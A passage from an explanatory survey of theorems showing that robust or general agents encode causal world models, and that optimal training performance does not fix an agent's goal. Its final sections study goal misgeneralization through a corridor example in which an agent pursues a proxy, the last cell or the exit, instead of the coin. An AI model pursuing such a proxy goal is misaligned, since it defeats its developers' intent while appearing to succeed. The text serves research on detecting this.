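|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P′ is the recovered distribution. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some arrows, but only ones whose effects are of about the same size as the regret.

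Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can compute an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model is slightly inaccurate, the policy's regret grows in proportion to the inaccuracy. This is the easier direction, and researchers already knew the result for exact models.

Together, the theorems imply that having low regret under these shifts is equivalent to having an approximate causal model. They also connect domain shifts to task shifts. One can recover the model from an agent's optimal policies for one utility under all domain shifts, then use the model to compute optimal policies for any other utility over the same variables. Richens and Everitt speculate that this could help explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make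 one learnable, since no reward will produce the model if the training data don't determine it.

The idea that good control requires a model is much older. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem" in 1970, and people often cite it as proof that every good controller of a system contains a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. Their own theorem comes much closer to proving the popular claim, but only for agents that are robust to change.

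### From one arrow to the whole graph

The general proof repeats the X and Y calculation, starting at the utility and working upstream. Let σ be the intervention the questioner wants to learn about, and let σ′ set every variable to values that make a different decision best. The questioner describes σ with probability q and σ′ otherwise. Let Δ₀ be the advantage, under σ′, of the decision that is best there over the one the agent switches to, and let Q be the same difference in expected score under σ. At the switch point the two decisions score equally:

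qQ + (1 − q)Δ₀ = 0, so Q = Δ₀(1 − 1/q)

In the example, Δ₀ = 1 and a switch at 5/9 gives Q = −0.8. This is the expected score from choosing 0 (0.1) minus the expected score from choosing 1 (0.9). To locate the switch point, the questioner draws q at random many times and counts how often the agent makes the decision that is best under σ′.

The questioner knows the direct causes of the utility, since the utility function is written in terms of them. To learn the mechanism behind one of these, or behind a variable further upstream, the questioner hides the agent's observations and fixes every variable that isn't on the path from that variable, C, to the utility. A local intervention then reduces C to two values: c′ if it would have been c′ anyway, and c″ in every other case. Let β(c) be the expected advantage when C = c, which the questioner can compute from the mechanisms already learned.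 Then Q is an average of β(c′) and β(c″), weighted by the probability of each, and solving for the unknown weight gives

P(c′ | pa) = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″))

To find the parents of C, the questioner changes the fixed variables one at a time. A variable is a parent if changing it while holding the others constant alters this probability.

Suppose the questioner has found that Y = 1 has probability 0.9 when X is set to 1 and 0.3 when X is set to 0, and now wants to know P(X = 1). This time the mixture leaves both variables alone with probability q and sets Y to 0 otherwise. The agent switches at q = 5/6, so P(Y = 1) is 0.6 without intervention. Since 0.6 = 0.9 × P(X = 1) + 0.3 × P(X = 0), P(X = 1) must be 0.5.

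Some variables matter to the score only because the agent observes them. Whether the alarm should ring depends on whether there is a fire, not on smoke, but smoke is the alarm's only evidence of fire. For these variables, the questioner leaves the relevant observation visible. Suppose the mixture lights a fire with probability q, and otherwise runs the smoke machine in a building with no fire. An alarm that detects smoke should ring when 0.9q exceeds 1 − q, so its decision should switch at q = 10/19. From that switch point, the questioner can calculate that a fire produces smoke 90% of the time.

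Although the utility is a single number, the policies that maximize it under all these shifts determine every causal relation among the variables upstream of it, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

They determine nothing about variables that are not upstream. If Y causes X in the first example, X has no effect on the score and the agent doesn't see it. The agent needs to know that X does not affect Y, but it can be optimal under every shift while knowing nothing about how Y affects X. Likewise, an agent scored only on detecting fires does not need to know whether its alarm frightens the residents. How much a robust agent must know about the world therefore depends on its utility, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to know about side effects that don't affect that utility.

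### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose the agent in the X and Y example may make any choice whose expected score is within δ of the best. Choosing 1 scores pq on average and choosing 0 scores 1 − pq, so either choice is allowed when the difference, 2pq − 1, is between −δ and δ. The agent can therefore switch at any value of q from (1 − δ)/(2p) to (1 + δ)/(2p). A questioner who treats the agent as optimal could estimate p to be anywhere from p/(1 + δ) to p/(1 − δ).

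| Regret allowed (δ) | Estimate if X causes Y (true p = 0.9) | Estimate if Y causes X (true p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 to 1.13 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 to 1.29 | 0.46 to 0.86 |

(An estimate above 1 can't be a probability, so the questioner would round it down. The figure below 0.5 corresponds to an agent that never switches at all.)

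With δ = 0.1 the two ranges are far apart, so the direction is still certain. They meet at δ = 0.2, and beyond that the agent's behaviour may not reveal the direction. With δ = 0.3, a switch before q = 0.58 still shows that X causes Y, and a switch after 0.72 shows that Y causes X, but an agent in either world could switch at 0.65. In general, two candidate probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger, can be confused once δ reaches (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁ + p₂), so strong effects can be identified from sloppier agents than weak effects can.

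The proof of Theorem 2 turns this into a cautious rule for drawing the graph. The questioner adds an arrow only if the error ranges with and without a change in the supposed cause do not overlap. The rule never adds a false arrow, but it misses weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables and a yes-or-no decision, with the joint distribution, direction of causation and utility function chosen at random. In their medical example of such an environment, a doctor can cure either of two diseases but can't observe them, and decides whether to prescribe a painkiller whose benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. A questioner who watches how the doctor's prescriptions change after each cure can work out whether one disease causes the other.

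The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions fell within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors also appeared to grow more slowly than in proportion to the regret.

That 30% is different from δ = 0.3 in the table. Before any intervention in the X and Y example, choosing 1 scores 0.6 and choosing 0 scores 0.4, so 30% of the difference is only 0.06. The program also computed the optimal policy for each environment and added errors to it, so the agents had not learned anything. The simulation is evidence that the procedure tolerates errors in a very small graph, but it doesn't show whether trained systems have regret this low under so many shifts.

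### The causal problem inside transfer learning

In transfer learning, a system trains on data from some environments and must perform well in others. Suppose an algorithm takes records of diseases and symptoms from one hospital and returns a low-regret diagnostic policy for every local shift. Theorems 1 and 2 show that those policies determine the causal graph. Since the algorithm computed them from the records, the records must determine the graph too. But records of two variables can't generally show which one causes the other, so no such algorithm can exist without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside transfer learning.

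The X and Y example shows how much a learner loses by not knowing the causal direction. At q = 2/3, Y = 1 has probability 0.6 if X causes Y and 0.4 if Y causes X. A learner that has seen only ordinary data must make the same choice in both worlds, so in one of them it scores 0.2 below the best choice. Choosing by coin toss would score 0.1 below the best choice in each world. More data of the same kind would not reduce either loss.

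Unlabelled data from the changed environments, which show X but not Y, could help a learner work out which variable causes the other. If Y causes X, a shift that sets Y to 1 raises the frequency of X = 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, while if X causes Y, the frequency stays at 0.5.

A neural network's inductive biases might still lead it to policies with low regret under all the shifts, but then the biases have supplied the causal information that the data lacked. In an environment with the same data but the opposite causal direction, the same biases would lead the network to policies with high regret under some of the shifts.

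### Agents whose actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt assumed unmediated tasks mainly to simplify their proofs, and they expected their theorems to extend to mediated tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their examples include a factory robot that moves through its workspace and transforms products, which changes the environment its score depends on.

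One of their worked examples has the same numbers as the X and Y case. The agent's decision D influences B, which may influence A, and the agent scores 1 if D = A. The questioner describes a mixed intervention to the agent, which is do(B = 0) with probability q and do(A = 1) otherwise. Setting B cuts off the agent's influence on it, so the same calculation applies. The agent switches decisions at q = 5/7, so the probability of A = 1 after do(B = 0) is 0.3. The same procedure gives 0.9 after do(B = 1), so B causes A.

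This proof needs more assumptions than the one for unmediated tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan list nine in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop version of the result. Several are familiar: the questioner knows the variables and the utility function, the variables include all common causes, and policies are available for every mixture of local interventions. No two causal effects may cancel exactly. The policies must also be optimal, and the paper leaves agents with some regret to later work.

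One of the new assumptions is that the questioner already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. The method then recovers the rest of the model. So the basic version of the result assumes that the immediate effects of the agent's own actions are known, rather than inferring them from its behaviour.

Another assumption is that no single decision is best for every combination of values of the utility's other direct causes. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's introductory example of a mediated task, an AI system turns on a sprinkler to keep the grass wet and is penalized for each use. If the wetness of the grass is held fixed, leaving the sprinkler off always scores higher, so the task as they describe it doesn't meet the condition. The assumption also rules out other tasks in which an action directly lowers the utility and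 is useful only for its effects.

They extend the method to agents that act repeatedly, using partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. They draw two consecutive time steps as one graph, give the earlier decision a fixed policy and treat it as part of the environment. The questioner can then learn how an action at one step affects the state at the next, which fills part of the gap left by the basic version. This requires the environment's mechanisms to stay the same over time. For example, if irrigation doesn't affect the soil during the rainy season, two rainy days would suggest that it never does. The utility in the two-step graph is only the reward at the second step, but a far-sighted agent will often give up reward at that step for more afterwards. The questioner therefore needs to know what the agent would do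 if only the second step counted.

If several agents share an environment, the questioner needs only one robust agent to recover the causal model. The questioner assigns the other agents fixed policies, recovers the model from the robust agent, and uses it to compute the best policies for the others. In AIhub's interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli suggested that knowledge extracted from a rover could speed up the training of a drone that works in the same place.

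No one can yet do this at a realistic scale. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables, and with twenty binary variables, one term in the running time alone exceeds a trillion steps. Ceriscioli told AIhub that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose, as part of a constructive proof. This limit also postpones one of Richens and Everitt's hopes, extracting readable causal models from systems that control things people don't fully understand, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor.

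### An agent that has to notice the change

In all these proofs, the agent receives a description of the change. Richens and Everitt defend this assumption by arguing that an agent that adapts equally well without the description must know at least as much.

The theorem is correct, but often no agent can meet its regret bound. Suppose an alarm sees only smoke. In one environment a fire produces the smoke, and in the other a smoke machine does and there is no fire. The alarm receives the same input in both, but the right decision in one is wrong in the other. Whatever it does, even if it rings at random, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. An alarm that isn't told about the change can't meet a tighter bound, so we can't use the theorem to infer what it knows.

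A more realistic theorem would require low regret only under changes that the agent could detect, and would measure regret against the best policy for an agent with the same observations. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* does not contain such a theorem. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) provides some of the formal tools for one. In its framework, an agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the environment and the intervention that may have changed it, and updates this distribution as it observes. The best achievable value is still a piecewise linear and convex function of the distribution, as in ordinary planning under partial observability, so existing planning methods still apply. The paper shows one way to build agents that cope with unannounced changes, but it doesn't prove that every agent that copes with them must work this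 way.

### How many changes the agent must handle

The theorems require low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every upstream variable, including hidden ones. No real system has passed such a test, and many of the interventions would be impossible to carry out. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much less.

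In the X and Y example, an agent needs to know less if it is robust to fewer kinds of change. An agent that is robust only to changes in Y has to know how often Y = 1, and nothing else. Its switch points are the same in both worlds, so the questioner can't learn anything about X from them. To learn the direction of the arrow, the questioner needs an agent that is also robust to changes in X. A few well-chosen changes can therefore be enough to identify any single arrow, and robustness to many others may be irrelevant.

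No real system satisfies the premise, so the theorem's contrapositive may be more useful: a system that lacks the causal model must do badly under some shift. If X causes Y but the agent behaves as if Y caused X, it switches at 5/6 instead of 5/9. Just before it switches, the probability that Y = 1 is about 0.75 but the agent still chooses 0, so its regret is about 0.5. In the opposite case, its worst regret is about 0.33. A developer who knows which causal relation a system has missed can work out which shifts will reveal the error, but good performance on many other tests doesn't show that the system has learned the relation.

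### A model in the behaviour or in the agent

The theorems describe what one can calculate from an agent's policies, but the agent itself need not represent or use any of it. Richens and Everitt formally claim that a sufficiently robust policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. An agent could be just an enormous table listing the best decision for every mixture of interventions. The decision changes from 0 to 1 at q = 5/9, so the table encodes the fact that X causes Y. But no entry stands for X, for Y or for an arrow between them, and the agent consults no model when it acts.

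Decision theory has a similar gap. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This doesn't show that people have such a function in their heads. The causal graph inferred from an agent's decisions also depends on which variables the questioner asks about. The same doctor's decisions might yield one graph over diseases and symptoms and another over cells and proteins, and neither has to match how the doctor thinks.

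A table is arguably unrealistic, because the number of combinations to store grows exponentially with the number of variables. A network of limited size that handles them all presumably has to compute its answers from something more compact. This efficiency argument is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. A compact representation might also differ a good deal from a causal graph.

The objection doesn't matter for learning what information an agent has, or for predicting its decisions under the changes the theorem covers, because the behavioural result is enough. But anyone who wants to find the model inside a network, monitor it or edit it needs evidence about the network's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment that provides such evidence, in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board in its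 activations. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not have occurred in its training games. The experiment showed directly, for that one system, that the network uses an internal model when it makes predictions.

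## Proofs that an agent able to pursue many goals encodes how its world works

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Like the proof of the domain-shift theorem, this proof is a procedure for questioning an agent, but the questioner varies the agent's instructed goal and keeps the environment fixed, rather than the reverse.

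### Instructions made of sub-goals

The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with transition probability P. The full list of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment, and is what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by a world model. The theorem assumes that the agent always sees the exact state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

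An instruction is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the instruction's depth. An instruction may also offer alternatives. For example, it could require a maintenance robot to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

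An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every instruction of at most that depth,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds)

If the best policy succeeds half the time and δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. This δ is a proportion, unlike the regret in the domain-shift theorem, which was a difference in expected utility.

### How an either-or instruction reveals a probability

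Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. A questioner who doesn't know this figure gives the robot two options. It can step left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or step right and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.

The first step shows which alternative the robot has chosen. After that it can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more probable alternative. The door opens more than twice with probability 0.62 and more than three times with probability 0.35. An optimal robot therefore steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. It switches at k = 3, the median number of openings, so the questioner can estimate P as 3/10.

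A robot that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late. If δ = 0.5, it can choose the less probable alternative only when that alternative is at least half as probable as the other. The table shows what the questioner might conclude.

| Failure rate allowed (δ) | Estimate of P from 10 pushes | Estimate of P from 100 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
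| 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

Even a robot that only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best policy reveals more with 100 pushes than a robot with δ = 0.5 does with ten. Over many pushes, the proportion of openings is almost always close to 0.3. If k is far from 30, one alternative is therefore almost certain to fail, and a robot that chose it would violate even a very lax requirement.

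### Why the horizon matters more than the success rate

The questioner can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. Each try takes two sub-goals (getting into position to act, and the outcome) and the first step takes one, so t tries need a depth of 2t + 1.

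For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.11 when δ = 0.1 and about 0.32 when δ = 0.9. But if the agent with δ = 0.9 is competent up to n = 501, its bound is 0.10, slightly tighter than that of the far more reliable agent with the shorter horizon. Perfect reliability (δ = 0) at n = 51 would also give a bound of 0.10. Reliability can't improve beyond that, but a longer horizon can always tighten the bound further for any δ below 1.

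The agent may still know little about rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the requirement.

The proof uses only a small family of either-or instructions for each transition, not every instruction up to depth n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later shows that instructions with two alternative sequences are enough, such as "the door opens three times in a row" or "it stays shut five times in a row". It also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The bound is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first step would get at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or instruction, yet nothing could be learned about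 the world from its choices.

Cifuentes's version holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in, but only because the instructions refer to the real states and set no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually complete all the tries, and it needs to know only which alternative is more probable. If the instructions referred to observations instead, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

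### Agents with immediate goals or a single goal

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot bound any transition probability from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the agent is optimal for every instruction of the form "be in one of these states after your next action".

Suppose one lever opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. An agent told to open the door immediately should pull the first lever, and an agent told to keep it shut should pull the second. The same choices are optimal if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, so the agent needs to know which lever is more likely to open the door, but not how likely. If both levers work equally well, any choice is optimal and the agent doesn't even need to rank them. Inferring the size of a probability from the agent's choices requires goals that make it weigh repeated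 successes against repeated failures, which takes more than one step.

Pursuing a single long-term goal isn't enough either. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy that is optimal for one fixed reward reveals about its environment. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals exactly N log₂ m bits for N states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full world model contains 1,900 independent probabilities. The many-goals theorem therefore depends mostly on the variety of goals, and it doesn't apply to a system that has learned to do one thing well.

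### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

Every agent failed completely on some instructions, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. With questions up to depth 100 or more, the average error was about 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and about 0.03 for those with 10,000. Deeper questions hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates, because 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state,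 and a frequency of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a theoretical explanation for why the procedure works. He proves that a low average failure rate is enough for it to work, even for agents that choose at random. The average error is then at most a term proportional to 1/√n plus a multiple of the average failure rate.

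The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with them. The procedure used only their choices, so it did recover a model from behaviour, but the agents were already known to have one. A stronger test would be whether the procedure also recovers a model from agents trained without an explicit one, which this experiment leaves open.

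### Certifying one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose choice depends only on the current state and the instruction, with no randomness and no memory of earlier steps. It proves that if the depth can grow without limit, no imperfect agent of this kind can meet the same δ for every instruction, whatever δ below 1 is chosen.

The proof repeats a task at which the agent is slightly worse than the best policy. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% as often as the best policy at fetching a key. If it must fetch the key 69 times in a row, returning to the start each time, it succeeds less than half as often as the best policy. With 230 repetitions, it succeeds less than a tenth as often.

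This is consistent with the many-goals theorem, which applies at any fixed depth, but it makes the theorem's limiting case less reassuring. The recovered model becomes perfect if δ stays below some fixed value as the horizon grows, and in this class only a perfect agent could keep δ below that value.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their questions offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries. An optimal agent's switch places P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(n + 1). For an agent with δ below 0.5 on these questions, they give the bound

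|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the earlier formula. However, n is the number of tries in this formula, not the number of sub-goals as in the earlier one, and 51 tries need a depth of 103. The next table compares the bounds at equal depth, again for P = 0.5.

| Depth | δ | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
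|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 | none |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.100 | none |
| 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

The newer bound is better for reliable agents with short horizons. With δ = 0.1, it never falls below 0.031, because the agent may choose either alternative whenever their probabilities are within 10% of each other. For neighbouring numbers of successes, this happens over a range of P that doesn't narrow as the number of tries grows.

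The certificate also requires the true value of the transition probability P as an input. The algorithm finds which values of P are consistent with the agent's choices and the chosen δ, and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. An auditor therefore needs a simulator or good data on the environment. But an auditor who already knows P can subtract it from the estimate to get the error, without needing a bound. The method is useful for mapping which parts of a known environment an agent understands, but it can't reveal how an unknown environment works.

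In a test environment with 20 states, about 29% of the sampled transitions passed with δ = 0.1 and n = 100. Lu and colleagues also tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. This suggests that certification can help predict where an agent will plan well, though two tasks in one maze are weak evidence.

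### New tasks need less causal knowledge than new environments

An agent that can pursue any goal in its environment may still not know what causes what. Richens and colleagues show this with a state made up of two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y.

Suppose pressing a button redraws both variables with the probabilities from the earlier X and Y example, which are consistent with either variable causing the other. An optimal policy for any instruction depends only on the transition probabilities, so an agent can be optimal for every instruction without knowing which variable is the cause.

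But if someone fixes X at 1, the right policy can depend on the direction, as it did in that example, so an agent that has to adapt needs to know the direction. The full causal model is enough for any new task on the same variables, so coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new tasks.

Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Nayebi makes this precise, assuming that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. He also shows that transition probabilities don't generally determine counterfactuals. For example, if two levers each open a door half the time, these probabilities don't determine whether the second lever would have worked on an occasion when the first failed.

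### The goal is an input

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives the world model from a policy and a set of goals. The questioner writes the goals, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues each one about as well as δ requires.

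As with the domain-shift theorem, a questioner who is wrong about what the agent pursues recovers the wrong model. Suppose the door-pushing robot has a charger on its left and steps left whenever the left-hand alternative is at least half as probable as the other. In the ten-push questions it switches at k = 2, so the questioner estimates P as 0.2 instead of 0.3. Assuming a small δ would rule this out, but that means assuming the robot follows every instruction nearly as well as possible.

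The theorem also does not determine what the agent does without an instruction. Two robots could respond identically to every instruction, but without one, the first might stand still while the second goes around opening doors. The questioner would recover the same world model from both. The theorem describes an agent that can pursue any goal in a large class, and when left to itself, such an agent might adopt any of those goals or something else.

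The agent that ran past the coin had no instructions. It had learned from one reward, and its developers had to infer from its behaviour what it was pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this kind of problem. Richens and colleagues note that even when a policy is optimal, one must know it in several environments to fully determine the reward.

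## Proofs that good training performance does not determine the goal

The theorems about world models assume that whoever questions the agent already knows its utility or instructions. Developers know only which utility they rewarded and how well the agent scored, and they have to infer from these what it will pursue in other environments. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about training, this inference can fail even for an agent that is optimal in every training environment.

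### Two goals that agree in every training level

Suppose an agent plays a corridor game in which each level is a row of cells with a coin in one of them. The agent sees the whole row, chooses a cell and walks to it, and the level then ends. The developers want the agent to collect the coin, so the intended utility U is 1 if it stops at the coin and 0 otherwise. A proxy utility Ũ is 1 if it stops in the last cell and 0 otherwise. In every training level, the coin is in the last cell.

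Walking to the last cell then earns 1 under both utilities, and stopping anywhere else earns 0 under both. A policy is therefore optimal for U in training exactly when it is optimal for Ũ. "Go to the coin" and "go to the last cell" are both optimal, and they produce the same walk in every training level. Even if the developers varied the corridor's length, wall colour and starting cell over a million levels, the two goals would still lead to the same behaviour as long as the coin stayed at the end.

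If we now put the coin in the fourth of ten cells, every policy that is optimal for Ũ goes to the tenth cell and scores 0 under U, when it could have scored 1.

Friedl and colleagues turn this pattern into three definitions. Let S be the set of training environments, each described as an intervention σ.

- Training has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if, for every σ in S, the two utilities have the same set of optimal policies.
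- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some intervention, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- An agent goal misgeneralizes on a set of new environments if it is optimal for U throughout S, and in the new environments is optimal for some other utility Ũ but very suboptimal for U.

The third definition is stricter than ordinary usage in requiring exact optimality, which no real agent achieves. It is also too loose, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some utility. For example, an agent that freezes when the coin moves is optimal for a utility that rewards standing still. To keep goal misgeneralization separate from capability failure, one has to limit Ũ to utilities that could reasonably count as goals, or add Shah and colleagues' test of whether the system could still have achieved the intended goal.

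### Lemma 1 and its premise

Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent optimal for U in every training environment. If training is ambiguous between U and some Ũ that substantially diverges from it, the method may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Γ be an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every intervention. Such an agent exists, because an agent here is only a map from interventions to policies, and under each intervention some policy is best for Ũ. In every training environment Γ's policy is optimal for Ũ, so by ambiguity it is optimal for U as well, and the method may output Γ. But there is an intervention under which every policy optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. Γ follows such a policy there, so it goal misgeneralizes. (This environment can't belong to S, since Γ is optimal for U throughout S.)

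The proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is also optimal for U. Suppose the agent could walk or run to the last cell, and the proxy rewarded only running there. Walking would be optimal for U but not for the proxy, so the two sets of optimal policies would differ. An agent that pursued the proxy would still get the maximum score in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this weaker condition to define a non-distinguishing level as one where every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

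The lemma's conclusion depends mostly on its premise about training. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. "May" here describes what the developers know, not how often each outcome occurs. A method that produced coin-seeking agents 999 times in 1,000 would still count as indifferent if the developers had no evidence of this.

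The premise also covers every mathematically possible agent, including ones too large or too strange for any real training run to produce. The lemma therefore proves only that an agent can perform optimally in training and still have the wrong goal. How likely this is depends on facts about training that the lemma does not cover.

### A coin out of place in one level in a hundred

The exact definition of perfect ambiguity no longer applies if the coin lies somewhere other than the last cell in even 1% of training levels, because in those levels only going to the coin is optimal for U.

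But real training stops short of the optimum, and developers accept agents that are good enough. An agent that always walks to the last cell has a regret of 1 in the unusual levels and 0 in the rest, so its average regret is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. Developers who accept any agent with an average regret of at most 0.02 will accept this one. A coin-seeking agent that fails in a random 1% of levels has the same average regret. In a deployment where half the coins are out of place, the coin-seeking agent's regret would still be about 0.01, while the regret of the agent that walks to the last cell would be 0.5. Spot checks may not help much either, since a random sample of 100 training levels has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no unusual level.

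Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, and a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in deployment, and ε the average regret that developers tolerate. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes in training, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and has an average regret of more than βC on the intended goal there. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, which loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average training regret is at most α.

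A bound on the worst case does exclude this policy. If regret must be at most 0.02 in every level, an agent with a regret of 1 in some levels fails, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem gives such a bound for training that minimizes worst-case regret. If agents see which level they are in, a policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret has a regret of at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same levels. The bound is weaker for agents that see less. Finding the levels where regret is high and training on them is a separate problem.

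Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes a bound on the agent's regret under each intervention separately. Test and benchmark scores are usually averages over a fixed distribution, so a high score may not show whether the agent has a causal model or whether it pursues the intended goal.

### An accurate model in an agent with the wrong goal

By definition, an agent with low regret on U under a set of shifts does not show goal misgeneralization on those shifts. If the set is broad enough for Richens and Everitt's theorem to apply, low regret also implies that the agent has an accurate causal model, but an agent can have an accurate model and still behave wrongly.

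The corridor game illustrates this if it is played in the dark, so that the agent can feel a draught but can't see the exit or the coin. The agent starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The exit is equally likely to be on either side, and the draught blows from the exit's side 90% of the time. In training, the coin is always by the exit. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the exit therefore both follow the draught, and both choose the correct side 90% of the time.

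Now suppose someone moves the coin to the side opposite the exit and tells both agents. The coin-seeking agent walks away from the draught and finds the coin 90% of the time. The exit-seeking agent keeps following the draught and still reaches the exit 90% of the time, but it finds the coin only 10% of the time, so its regret on U is 0.8.

The exit-seeking agent is not mistaken about the world. If it is optimal for Ũ under every shift, the same theorem implies that it must encode how often the exit is on each side and how the draught depends on the exit. It may also know exactly where the coin is and still walk away from it towards the exit.

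### Whether the model's coverage reveals the goal

To be robust, the coin-seeking agent must know how the coin's position depends on the exit's, but the exit-seeking agent doesn't need to, because the coin isn't upstream of its utility. So it might be possible to infer an agent's goal by recovering its causal model, seeing which variables it covers, and working out which utility would require that coverage. This idea is an inference from the theorems, not a published result, and it is less useful than it first appears.

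The recovery procedure takes the utility as an input, so a questioner who wrongly assumes that the exit-seeking agent pursues the coin will recover a wrong model unless further questions expose the mistake.

But the simplest such question can be answered without the recovered model. In a distinguishing environment with the coin on the left and the exit on the right, a questioner can tell the agent where each one is and see which way it goes. Recovering the full causal model from behaviour requires learning the agent's policy under every intervention, including those that create distinguishing environments. Anyone able to recover the model could therefore learn what the agent does in those environments directly.

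Coverage could add something only if the model came from elsewhere, for example from examining a network's internals. Even then, the evidence would be lopsided:

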